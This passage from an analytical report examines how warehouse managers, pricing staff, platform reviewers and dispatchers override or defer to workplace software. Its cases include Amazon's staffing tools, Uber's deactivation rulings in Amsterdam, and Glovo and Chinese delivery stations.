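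How often managers go beyond executing the data remains unknown, because none of these studies counts corrections. Comparing managers' accounts with those of their workers would help, and *Lost in Automation?* (*Work and Occupations*, 2025) is better designed for this than the Polish study. It draws on 51 interviews with middle managers and shop-floor workers at three Spanish dark stores, which are shops that only fill delivery orders. Researchers can therefore check whether workers recognise the leniency that managers remember. If they don't, the managers may be flattering themselves, or may be hiding their help from the workers as well as from their bosses.

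### Bringing disagreement into the open

People at some logistics companies argue about their software more openly. *Between control and participation* (2024), a case study from the industry, follows negotiations among managers, engineers, data scientists, workers and workers' representatives. They bargained while the company was deciding what the system was for, producing the data and using the results. The study concludes that conventional companies, unlike platforms, can automate management decisions only within narrow limits.

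The timing of an objection matters. If a manager can object while others are still choosing the measure, the objection sounds like advice and may prevent hundreds of bad flags. Amazon's managers in Poland receive their metrics from elsewhere, so by the time they find a fault, any objection criticizes something their superiors already rely on.

Zanoni and colleagues studied warehouses belonging to nine companies, three in each of three countries. They found that workers and their representatives had little or no say in decisions about technology. Coordinating work through digital devices had also substantially reduced contact between people, so supervisors probably have fewer chances to hear why someone is slow. Miszczyński and Pieczka co-wrote both this report and the Amazon study, so the two are not fully independent.

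The report recommends guaranteeing human involvement in personnel decisions that rely on workers' data. That alone would do little for the managers in the Polish interviews, who are already involved and get into trouble when they take the role seriously. They would benefit more from a second proposal, to have employers and workers' representatives negotiate how the software works, including the data it uses. The fairness of a target would then no longer depend on whether one manager dares to object in a meeting.

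*The Algorithm's Middlemen* adds that unions and works councils should represent middle managers too. These bodies could then pass on a manager's complaint about a faulty score without identifying the manager.

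## When do managers override staffing software, and how do companies respond?

Amazon's managers in Poland mostly hid their disagreements with the software. At some of its American warehouses in 2026, managers complained in a company chat channel and asked engineers to switch off software that was moving their staff. They thought the software left busy areas short of people and lacked information that they had on the floor. Amazon had already concluded that advice alone wouldn't change how managers used their staff, and it planned to limit how far they could depart from the software's recommendations.

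These managers clearly contested the system over where people should work. The dispute did not involve penalties, so the case is weak evidence that they would object as readily to an unfair warning.

### What the staffing software decides

A large warehouse has to divide its workers among unloading, storing, picking, packing and loading, and the right division changes during the day. Amazon's managers used to decide the division with Excel and intuition, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Starting in about 2014, the company flew spreadsheet experts from its warehouses to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. An early version recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

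Business Insider obtained internal planning documents and chat messages, and described newer tools in June and July 2026. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an account of the July report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists three: DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving employees, and Right Link Station automatically tracks when employees in support roles check in.

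Full Facility Load Balancing forecasts package volumes and, about every three minutes, recalculates how many people each job needs, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). If one area has too many people and another too few, it identifies workers to move. Amazon's pilot concentrated on loading packages into outbound carts, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

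Amazon's planners projected annual savings of nearly 7 million labour hours (roughly 3,500 full-time jobs) and $193 million (about $28 per hour saved). Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models. The planners also hoped to reach every robotics-equipped fulfilment centre in North America in 2026, while Amazon described a test at a few American sites.

Software that recalculates every three minutes is hard to oversee because it can produce 200 sets of recommendations in a ten-hour shift. A manager who spent one minute on each set would need three hours and 20 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for AutoFlow, which updated every 15 minutes. Managers using the newer tool will probably have to accept most recommendations without checking them, or ignore most of them.

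### Letting the software fail

In the spring of 2019, Amazon executives told managers at BFI4, the company's flagship warehouse outside Seattle, to rely on AutoFlow. Managers could override the software if they saw something go wrong, but they mostly had to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" and learn from the result. Shobe believed the team would have done better than the software and found the instruction hard to accept.

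At first AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later, but it improved over time.

Unlike the Polish managers' private forecasts, this approach let engineers see the software's failures, but workers had to put up with the pointless moves. Amazon could instead have let managers override bad recommendations and record their reasons. That would have spared workers some of those moves and taught engineers much of what they needed to know, though not what each rejected plan would have done.

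Amazon hoped that automation would also give managers more time for people. Maju Kuruvilla, a former engineering executive, said the company had noticed some managers becoming little more than "faces behind laptops". Alicia Boler Davis, who ran the fulfilment centres in 2021, wanted managers to spend most of their time on safety and their staff. Staffing software that made this possible could improve oversight elsewhere, because supervisors would have more time to ask why someone had stopped scanning. But a shift supervisor in Oregon who managed hundreds of people told Bloomberg Businessweek about scrambling all day without time to talk to them.

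### Managers ask for it to be switched off

By early 2026 Amazon was testing controls that stop managers from departing from the software's recommendations. Soon after the first test, one warehouse manager asked on Slack for the controls to be turned off immediately and said an explanation would follow. Within minutes a product manager agreed to suspend them. Other managers repeatedly asked for the same thing, or for site leaders to be able to turn the controls off themselves.

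Many managers thought the software's decisions didn't fit conditions on the floor. It would recommend cutting staff after a brief dip in package volume, or take people away from urgent work. One manager complained that automated staffing changes kept packages circulating through the building when workers should have processed them the first time.

A real dip in work can be too short to justify moving someone. Suppose an area is quiet for ten minutes and the walk to another job takes four minutes each way. A worker who goes and returns in time for the next rush does only two minutes of useful work. A manager who knows that a delayed truck is about to arrive can foresee this even when the software has no data on the truck.

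Other complaints were about the controls. Managers couldn't reassign idle employees, and employees couldn't receive new tasks while different systems synchronised.

One manager doubted that the software accounted for differences between people. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes the manager asking whether it knew that Henry, who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds, was "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds. Such knowledge is useful if the job requires strength, but relying on it could also lead a manager to discriminate by age, so an employer has some reason to ask why managers reject a recommendation.

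According to IT之家, some managers overrode the software because they wanted extra people to maintain their area's output, while others believed the work required more staff than it recommended. Amazon also acknowledged in an internal document that some warehouses had assigned too many people, exploited loopholes or edited time records to "hide" hours. This supports a claim by one of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees about managers hiding hours to improve their throughput figures.

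The many reports on the case, including BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, all rely on Business Insider's documents and messages. Amazon said that only a handful of managers used the Slack channel, and that it was meant to collect feedback on a pilot. Managers who were happy with the software had little reason to post there, so the messages are good evidence of why managers object but not of how many do.

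### Amazon's case for enforcement

Amazon's planners treated the overrides as a reason to restrict managers. They wrote that optimised recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless the system enforced limits. They called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism" and set "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026. In the meantime, Amazon would track manual changes more closely and gradually limit how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations.

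The planners also argued that they couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. They had a point, because if the software recommends ten people, a manager keeps 12 and the packages leave on time, nobody can tell whether ten would have been enough. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would have no results from managers' own decisions to compare. It could instead enforce the recommendations during randomly chosen hours, let managers decide during the rest, and compare delays, costs and injuries.

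Another planned measure of success was fewer manual interventions in staffing. Like any override rate, this number is weak evidence by itself, because complete enforcement would bring it to zero even if every recommendation were wrong.

Enforcement also leaves managers responsible for the results of staffing decisions they don't control. A manager who has to give up two people may still have to explain why packages left late. Shopifreaks notes that it is hard to make managers trust software while holding them accountable for its decisions. For a manager in that position, keeping the two extra people is a sensible precaution, even if it costs the warehouse as a whole more than it saves.

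Amazon told Business Insider that the account's central premise was wrong and that managers still made the final staffing decisions, with the software only giving them better information. It also said that the quotations came from an early planning document and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. Amazon had used similar language in October 2025, when *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented another AI system, Project Eluna, as a tool to help operators make more informed decisions.

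The two accounts can be reconciled if managers had the final say for most of the pilot and enforcement was a plan that Amazon tested briefly. They can't both describe the intended result, because a manager who can't depart from a recommendation isn't making the final decision. For staffing, hard enforcement would come close to Wood's full level of automation, which allows managers no intervention. Someone at headquarters, away from the warehouse floor, could still turn the system off, as the product manager did.

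Amazon may never carry out the plan. By February 2026, it had stopped using in its operations Blue Jay, a system of robotic arms that it had announced alongside Project Eluna.

### Do overrides improve results?

The Slack messages aren't enough to determine whether the managers made better staffing decisions than the software. Researchers have measured the effects of overrides in other businesses, where managers changed software's decisions about stock and prices.

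Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with a retailer of car spare parts that used a data-driven tool but let its merchants, the staff responsible for its products, override it. Their *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, but worse with mature ones.

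A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history for a new product, so what a merchant has heard from customers is more useful. If the same is true of staffing, managers should be most useful when something has just changed, such as a conveyor jam or a group of new recruits, and least useful when they override a forecast for an ordinary Tuesday because it feels too low.

Pricing software also makes mistakes that almost any person would notice. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that algorithms priced at $23 million and thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. It can be worth continuing to let managers override the software for such cases, even if their everyday changes lose money.

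Their own study examined seven clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, in which managers could adopt or override price cuts recommended by software (IESE Business School, 2023). An earlier pilot of the software had raised clearance revenue by about 6%, but at first managers often didn't follow its recommendations. They were more likely to follow them when the software predicted that a product would sell out, which suggests that they were paying more attention to leftover stock than to revenue.

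Zara added a measure of revenue to the screen, and later a reference value to compare it with. It didn't force managers to comply or change the optimisation behind the recommendations. Managers then followed the recommendations more often, and revenue rose. According to UCLA Anderson Review, managers responsible for countries where Zara owned the stores changed their behaviour only slightly after the revenue measure appeared, because they had already begun to take revenue into account.

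Amazon could try something similar, for example by showing managers how many packages are waiting in the area that needs their staff. This would help if managers reject recommendations because they can't see the shortage elsewhere. It would help much less if they can see the shortage but their bosses judge them only on their own area. In that case, the company would have to change what it rewards.

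Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied overrides at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. Algorithms price most of its products, and managers monitor the prices and can change them. In two field experiments covering around 700,000 products, some overrides improved the company's results and others harmed them. The researchers could predict which overrides were likely to be harmful, so the company could block those and keep the rest.

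Blocking only harmful overrides can be better than banning all of them. Suppose managers make 100 changes, of which 60 lose €10 each and 40 gain €12 each, for a total loss of €120. Banning all 100 avoids the loss, but blocking only the 60 bad ones leaves a gain of €480. A real filter would make mistakes and gain less, but it could still do better than a uniform limit on how far managers may depart from the software, which would block good and bad changes alike.

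A company can also use deviations to improve its software, which it couldn't do if it simply prevented them. Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem studied packers, not supervisors, at warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022). Packers departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they had information the software lacked, such as whether an item would fold or fit. In an experiment, the researchers predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions in advance. Packing those orders then took 4.5% less time.

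All these studies measure overrides by their effect on the business. That is reasonable for coat prices, but when a supervisor excuses an unfair warning, the benefit may not show up in anything the company measures. If Amazon trained a filter like Zalando's on output alone, the filter could end up blocking the overrides that protect workers.

### Protecting output and protecting workers

A manager may override software to protect the output figures their superiors judge them on, for example by refusing to release two people because the area might miss its target. A manager may also do it to protect a worker from a penalty, lost pay or excessive strain, for example by cancelling a warning because a scanner broke.

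A single override often protects both output and workers. Suppose 12 people handle 1,200 packages an hour, or 100 each. If the software removes two of them, the other ten have to handle 120 each to maintain the same output. A manager who keeps all 12 protects the area's output and spares everyone a faster pace. Similarly, a worker who can't receive a new task while two systems synchronise might accumulate idle time through no fault of their own. A manager who gets the enforcement switched off may prevent the worker from being flagged for that idle time without thinking about it.

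Henrietta might also be glad to avoid the heavy work. But the manager argued that Henry did it better, and the same argument could count against her when someone decides whose contract to renew. A manager's motive is easier to judge when the manager's and worker's interests conflict. If sparing a worker means, for instance, missing a target or arguing with human resources, a manager who still overrides the software is probably doing it for the worker.

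These cases might suggest that managers fight for their output and rarely for their staff. The American managers complained openly about losing people, and a product manager answered one of them within minutes. In Poland, a manager lost the support of human resources by standing up for workers too often. Managers also have more incentive to protect output, because a staff shortage shows up in their own figures the same day, whereas an unfair warning mainly hurts someone else.

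The cases in the research don't line up so neatly:

| What managers did | Whom it mainly protected | How openly they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for staffing controls to be switched off (United States, 2026) | The manager's output | Openly, in a channel for feedback |
| Edited records to hide hours (United States) | The manager's figures | Secretly |
| Adjusted staffing because they distrusted forecasts (Poland) | The manager's output | Mostly secretly |
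| Excused idle minutes (JFK8, under the 2019 rules) | The worker | Openly, on a form that human resources saw |
| Excused low scores after breakdowns (Poland) | The worker | Mostly secretly |

The Polish managers hid both kinds of override, while American supervisors excused idle minutes as part of their official duties. Whether managers act openly therefore seems to depend at least as much on whether the company has invited objections as on who benefits from them. Amazon asked for comments on its staffing pilot and required the conversations about idle time at JFK8, but it did not similarly invite managers to question productivity targets.

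The number of overrides also doesn't show whether a manager cares more about output or about treating workers fairly. Suppose 40 of 100 staffing recommendations and ten of 100 idle-time flags are wrong. A manager rejects 30 of the wrong recommendations, clears all ten wrong flags and changes nothing else. That manager has overridden three times as many recommendations as flags, but has caught 75% of the bad recommendations and 100% of the unfair flags.

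The two kinds of override also take different amounts of effort. A manager can keep people in an area by not moving them, whereas clearing a flag at JFK8 required a conversation and a form. That extra work alone might lead a supervisor to leave more flags in place, even if they cared just as much about the worker. Hard enforcement of staffing instructions would reverse the difference, because managers could no longer override the software by ignoring it.

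The evidence supports the claim that managers resist software that threatens their output, sometimes openly and persistently, and they have strong reasons to. But nobody has shown that they contest such decisions far more readily than unfair penalties, because no study compares how the same managers handle both. Amazon is well placed to make the comparison because it plans to track manual staffing changes more closely, and supervisors at JFK8 already had to write down workers' explanations for idle time. An independent audit of both sets of records, covering the same managers, could compare how often they catch the software's mistakes in each.

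## What do human reviewers and dispatchers change on ride-hailing and delivery platforms?

On ride-hailing and delivery platforms, the people who decide whether a deactivation stands usually work in another city or country and see only a file, whereas a warehouse supervisor can walk over to the worker whose figures look wrong. Platforms rarely publish how often these reviewers overrule the software when it flags a worker. When drivers challenged Uber in Amsterdam, the company couldn't show that its reviewers had contributed much, although that doesn't prove they did nothing. Appeals have restored many accounts, particularly where a union argued the driver's case. Dispatchers and station managers, who deal with couriers during the shift, can reassign orders but often have less say over whose account stays open.

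### Two reviewers in Kraków

Uber uses software to detect signs of fraud, such as detours that inflate a fare. Four drivers from Britain and Portugal lost their accounts after the software flagged such signs, and they sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. They argued that software alone had made the decisions, a practice that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

Uber replied that the software only flagged suspected fraud. A specialised risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience to confirm or rule it out. According to the law firm De Clercq, two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention".

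The court had not examined how the team worked. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested Uber's description, and under Dutch civil procedure a court can treat an uncontested statement as established. The judgment is therefore poor evidence of what the reviewers did.

Requiring two reviewers to agree on a deactivation could protect drivers, because either one can stop it. Suppose each reviewer independently recognises half of the false accusations. Both will miss the same one a quarter of the time, so together they prevent 75% of wrongful deactivations. If the second reviewer follows the first, they prevent 50%. If both look only at the data that led the software to flag the driver, they may prevent hardly any.

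The same court reached the opposite result in another case, in which Uber did not appear. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts within a week on the ground that software alone had deactivated them. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* quotes the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, as saying that bailiffs had delivered the summons to Uber's headquarters. Uber said it would contest the judgment. In both cases, the court heard only one side's account of whether anyone reviewed the deactivations.

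A third case concerned Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain. Its software deducted money from drivers' earnings, and the court found that these deductions were automated decisions under Article 22. Ekker, cited in UK Human Rights Blog (2021), said no court had previously made such a finding about workers.

### What Uber failed to show

The drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three of the four who had lost their Uber accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, describes the process Uber presented to the court. A program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and the protocols then required the two employees to consider facts beyond the software's output. As written, the protocols were close to what the law requires.

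Uber offered little evidence that the employees had followed these protocols. The court found that it had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Several things were missing:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions about these three drivers.
- The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted them or let them give their side. The messages announcing the deactivations did not even specify what they had done wrong.
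- The reviewers' qualifications were unclear, as TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* notes, and they had made their decisions remotely.
- There were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had blocked a driver temporarily, talked to them, and only then decided whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed this driver before deactivating the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really been involved. The deactivation is compatible with real oversight, but the court did not establish whether a good answer in the interview would have changed the outcome.

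For the other three drivers, the court found only that Uber had not shown that human review took place. A company that relies on such review has to substantiate it, so the legal result is the same whether two reviewers studied each file for an hour and left no useful record or clicked "confirm" within seconds. The judgment is therefore not evidence that the reviewers ignored the files.

Uber was well placed to show whether its reviewers changed outcomes, because it could have disclosed how many fraud signals they had rejected. If they had cleared 30 of every 100 suspected drivers, they would have been changing outcomes, whether or not they picked the right 30. Uber may have kept such figures secret, never collected them, or known that they would not help.

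### A penalty over the missing explanation

The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to tell drivers which factors led to their deactivation and roughly how much weight each carried. Uber objected that fraudsters and competitors could exploit the information, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold all of it.

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers an adequate explanation, though its explanation to a third was sufficient. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

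ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had responded to the order mainly by describing its human review in more detail and arguing again that the decisions were not automated. The judge refused to reopen the question. Uber's response makes it somewhat more likely that some review process existed, but gives little evidence of whether reviewers ever changed a decision.

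The driver whom Uber had interviewed also did worse on the GDPR's right to an explanation of a decision's logic. The Court of Appeal rejected this driver's request because it held that the right applies only when the decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises that reading in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, because software can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020.

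The criticism is persuasive because a driver who is asked about a suspicious detour can answer much better after learning which trip and which pattern the software flagged. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that improves its human review may owe the driver less information. The Platform Work Directive avoids this problem because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that software only supports.

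### Suspended first and reviewed later

The Dutch data protection authority reached a firmer conclusion about a different set of decisions when it fined Uber in August 2026. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has since stopped the violations. It has also appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

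Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber disputes part of the finding. The company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also argued that few drivers were affected, citing the 126 in Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't show how many drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

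The two descriptions of how fraud cases are handled can both be true. The software may have blocked drivers immediately, and a reviewer may have decided afterwards whether to make the block permanent. Even a careful reviewer can then restore the driver's account but not the lost working days. If a driver who normally earns €150 a day waits three days for a reviewer to find out that a detour was due to roadworks, the driver has lost €450.

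The timing of the review also affects who loses money when reviewers are overloaded. If a driver keeps working until someone has looked at the file, the platform loses money to any fraud that continues during the backlog. If the software suspends the driver first, the driver loses income while waiting. A platform might reasonably suspend people at once when passengers are in danger, but immediate suspension is harder to justify for a disputed €4 detour.

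| Decision | Whom or what it concerned | Finding on human involvement | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| District Court, March 2021 | Four drivers accused of fraud | Meaningful | The drivers did not contest Uber's description |
| District Court, reported in April 2021 | Six other drivers | No meaningful involvement | Uber did not appear |
| Court of Appeal, April 2023 | Three of the first four drivers | Not shown to be much more than symbolic | No evidence of contact with the drivers or of influence on the decisions |
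| Court of Appeal, April 2023 | The fourth driver | Plausible | Uber had interviewed the driver |
| Data protection authority, August 2026 | Suspensions for suspected fraud; deactivations for low ratings | None | The authority's own investigation; Uber has appealed |

A newer Dutch case is about how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, decisions it makes far more often. The foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software makes these decisions without human involvement, according to a summary of the claims on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website. Nobody could review every such decision while a passenger waits. If the claim succeeds, Uber might have to rely on one of the exceptions to Article 22 and let drivers ask for human intervention afterwards. A person could also check samples of past allocations for patterns, such as a group of drivers who consistently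 receive the worst trips.

### What the reviewers' job involves

Uber's *Risk and Compliance Specialist*, an undated advertisement for a job in Kraków, assigns 90% of the workload to reviewing, case by case, the accounts of "earners", Uber's term for drivers and couriers. Another version, reposted on The Muse as *Risk and Compliance Specialist*, adds appeals and unusual cases from across Europe, the Middle East and Africa to the duties.

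These advertisements confirm that Uber has employed people to review accounts by hand, but they don't show how anyone handled the drivers in the Amsterdam case. The stated purpose of the reviews is to "surface illegitimate and high-risk activities" and limit financial losses, which indicates what the company values. Reviewers could still clear innocent drivers, but the advertisements don't present that as an achievement.

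A reviewer's two possible mistakes also affect Uber differently. Restoring a fraudster's account may lose Uber money that it can trace to that decision. If the reviewer instead confirms a false accusation, the driver loses an income, while other drivers pick up the trips. Unless Uber counts wrongful deactivations as carefully as fraud losses, reviewers have reason to be cautious about restoring accounts.

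Uber also wants the Kraków staff to summarise trends for its risk investigators so that the company can improve its processes. A reviewer who sees the same false alarm in files from five countries can report that the rule is faulty, and a single change might spare hundreds of drivers. That could make the reviewer more useful than a warehouse supervisor who quietly excuses one worker. It is unknown whether reviewers report false alarms as readily as new types of fraud.

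Workers may be unable to reach human reviewers even on platforms that have them. Fairwork (2026), a research project that rates platforms' working conditions, assessed seven platforms in Poland. Glovo, Pyszne.pl and Babysits could document an effective process for appealing against deactivations and other penalties. The researchers found no evidence that workers at Uber, Uber Eats, Bolt or Wolt could reach human support within a reasonable time. Such support may exist, but a driver with a blocked account would have the same difficulty finding it. Drivers in Warsaw may therefore find Uber's reviewers in Kraków no easier to reach than drivers in London do.

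### When the software doesn't recognise a face

Fraud reviews often require judgement about what a driver intended. Platforms also check whether two photographs show the same person, to stop people from renting out their accounts. These checks can go wrong even though they look simpler, as happened to Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England.

Uber Eats asked couriers to take selfies, which facial recognition software compared with their profile pictures. In 2021 the company removed Manjang from the platform after a failed check, citing "continued mismatches". Manjang brought a race discrimination claim with support from the ADCU and Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, and the company settled in March 2024. The Commission was concerned that Manjang had received no warning of the deactivation and had no effective way to challenge the software.

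Uber said that its checks included "robust human review" and that automated facial verification was not the reason Manjang had temporarily lost access. Either the human part of the process failed, or software made the decision and the human review Uber described did not prevent it. Because the case settled, no tribunal determined which happened, or whether the technology discriminated.

The selfies were of Manjang, but a reviewer could still have failed to recognise him because people are often poor at matching photographs of strangers. A reviewer who knows that the software has found a mismatch may also look for differences. A second person reviewing the photographs would share some of these weaknesses, but a video call or a visit to a local office with an identity document would provide new evidence. A team leader who had worked with Manjang could have quickly confirmed his identity.

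### No one to ask at Foodinho

In 2021, Italy's data protection authority found that Foodinho, the Italian company that runs Glovo's delivery service, had no adequate procedure for riders to obtain human intervention, express their views or contest its software's decisions, including decisions that excluded them from work. The software scored riders and gave those with higher scores earlier access to shifts. The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million.

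The authority investigated again after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. After his death, Foodinho's system sent notice that it had deactivated his account for breaking the terms and conditions. In November 2024 the authority fined the company another €5 million and again found that it had not properly protected riders' right to human intervention. The authority also ordered the company to change the messages riders receive when it blocks or deactivates their accounts.

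Anybody who knew about the accident would have stopped that message. A remote reviewer might not have known, because the file could have shown only a missed delivery and a rider who had stopped responding. The power to cancel a deactivation is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of mistake. Someone also has to call the rider or ask colleagues before treating silence as misconduct.

The Italian authority's main concern was the lack of safeguards, so its findings don't show that Glovo's reviewers ignored riders' explanations. Glovo's better result in Poland, which Fairwork assessed in a later year, doesn't necessarily conflict with those findings. A company can have a documented appeals process in one country and an inadequate one in another, even with similar software.

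### Who gets an account back

The best available figures on how often someone reverses a deactivation come from appeals. The highest is 80%, from Washington State, and it covers only drivers who had the Drivers Union's help.

The figure reflects an unusual arrangement in which the Drivers Union runs a driver resource centre, funded by a small charge on each trip under a 2022 state law. A driver who disputes a deactivation can therefore have a representative without paying a lawyer. The representative can ask for the evidence, organise the driver's explanation and notice when a platform keeps making the same accusation. Reviewers on an appeal may then have information that the first reviewers lacked.

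A reversal can result from missing evidence or from a careless first review. Suppose a passenger complains of dangerous driving, a reviewer confirms the deactivation, and the union later supplies a dashcam recording that clears the driver. The first reviewer may have considered everything in the file but failed to ask for more, which calls for earlier contact with drivers. In another case, a second reviewer may reverse the decision using the same file because the first didn't read it properly. The platform would then need better reviewers.

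Human Rights Watch's Texas survey found a lower figure, with nearly half of the deactivated workers later cleared, but it covered few cases. Of the 127 workers surveyed, 40 had lost access to an account at some point, so "nearly half" means fewer than 20 people. Unlike the Washington figure, the Texas one isn't limited to drivers who had gone to a union for help. Some of the workers who were never cleared may have been innocent but unable to get a proper review.

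The two figures come from different workers, platforms and accusations, so they don't show that union representation raises the chance of success from about 50% to 80%. When the centre can't help every driver who asks for representation, a better test would be to offer it to a random half of them and compare how many in each half get their accounts back.

Even a successful appeal may come too late to protect a driver's income if the wait is as long as Washington's median of 111 days. Seattle has tried to start part of the process earlier for couriers and other app-based workers, whom the state law on ride-hailing doesn't cover. Since January 2025, a city ordinance has generally required platforms to give these workers 14 days' notice of a deactivation and the records behind it, except in cases such as serious misconduct. Platforms must also provide an internal procedure for challenging the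 decision. A courier who clears up a misunderstanding during those 14 days may never appear in the figures on reversals, so a successful law could reduce both the number of appeals and the share that workers win.

### What dispatchers can do during a shift

Food-delivery companies also employ dispatchers, who can step in before a problem reaches a reviewer. *The App as a Boss?* (2018), by Ivanova, Bronowicka and colleagues, describes how dispatchers at Deliveroo and Foodora in Berlin dealt with problems that the software couldn't resolve. For example, a rider with a flat tyre needed a dispatcher to pass the order to another rider.

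Suppose a courier already carrying two orders is waiting for a third that is 15 minutes late. If the courier stays, all three customers get their food late. A dispatcher who tells the courier to leave and gives the delayed order to someone else keeps the other two deliveries on time, and perhaps spares the courier a poor score. This overrides the software's plan, but it won't appear in records of overturned penalties because the courier was never flagged.

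Reassigning an order can also move the problem to another courier. If the second courier is already busy, the late delivery ends up on that courier's record. The dispatcher has changed the software's decision without correcting how it judges delays. To correct that, someone would have to record that the restaurant was at fault and exclude the delay from both couriers' figures.

Dispatchers have to keep orders moving, so they may intervene to ask a tired rider to take one more delivery or to press someone who has stopped to start again. They can spot both accidents and unauthorised breaks on the live map, so riders may experience their calls sometimes as help and sometimes as surveillance.

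Access to human reviewers and dispatchers varies between platforms. *Platform-Capital's 'App-etite' for Control* (2020), by Veen, Barratt and Goods, found that Deliveroo and Uber Eats in Australia controlled couriers through more than algorithms, but also obscured how they managed performance. Couriers who don't know how the platform judges them, or whether a person is involved, can hardly tell a dispatcher what needs correcting.

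A dispatcher's knowledge could help a remote reviewer if the two shared records. For example, a courier might be flagged for being slow after a dispatcher told them to wait at a restaurant. The dispatcher knows the reason for the delay but can't cancel the penalty. The reviewer with that power sees only the delay, so the courier has to prove that the instruction existed. A short note from the dispatcher would settle the question.

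### Station managers in China

China's large food-delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, have given local managers a bigger role. Many of their couriers belong to a delivery station, often run by a subcontractor. The platform's software assigns most orders, but the station manager organises shifts, holds meetings and can move orders between couriers when someone falls behind. Couriers without a station have more freedom over their hours, but depend on the app and a customer-service line when something goes wrong.

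In *Delivering Solidarity* (2021), Ya-Wen Lei compared the two arrangements to explain why some Chinese couriers protest more than others. Couriers attached to stations could take complaints to human supervisors, and Lei found that the way their platforms organised work tended to contain grievances, while the arrangement for couriers without stations tended to escalate them. This suggests that local managers resolve some disputes, or at least make couriers less likely to protest about them. It doesn't establish that couriers with a station manager receive fewer wrong penalties.

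A station manager can have both the dispatcher's knowledge and some of a supervisor's authority. If a customer gives the wrong address, the manager can help the courier explain it to the platform. If the courier's vehicle breaks down, the manager can reassign the remaining orders and choose not to add a station penalty. The manager can only ask the platform to withdraw its own penalty, so that penalty may still stand.

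Managers also have strong reasons to be harsh. Platforms assess stations on measures such as punctuality and complaints, so one courier's late deliveries can hurt the whole station. A manager may respond by giving difficult orders to the fastest couriers, pressing people to work during storms when others stay at home, or fining those who miss a meeting. These actions add to the software's pressure on couriers, even when the software has made no mistake.

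A courier's relationship with the station manager matters more than it would with a remote reviewer. A good manager knows that a courier is usually reliable and that the lift in a particular building is broken. A vindictive one can give that courier the worst shifts and refuse to support an appeal. A remote reviewer who has never met either of them can offer some protection, but only if the courier can send the reviewer an explanation without going through the station.

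## Why do overseers defer to the system?

An overseer may leave a wrong flag in place because they mistakenly believe the software. They may also doubt it but decide that objecting isn't worth the trouble, which can be a reasonable response to how their employer distributes work, credit and blame.

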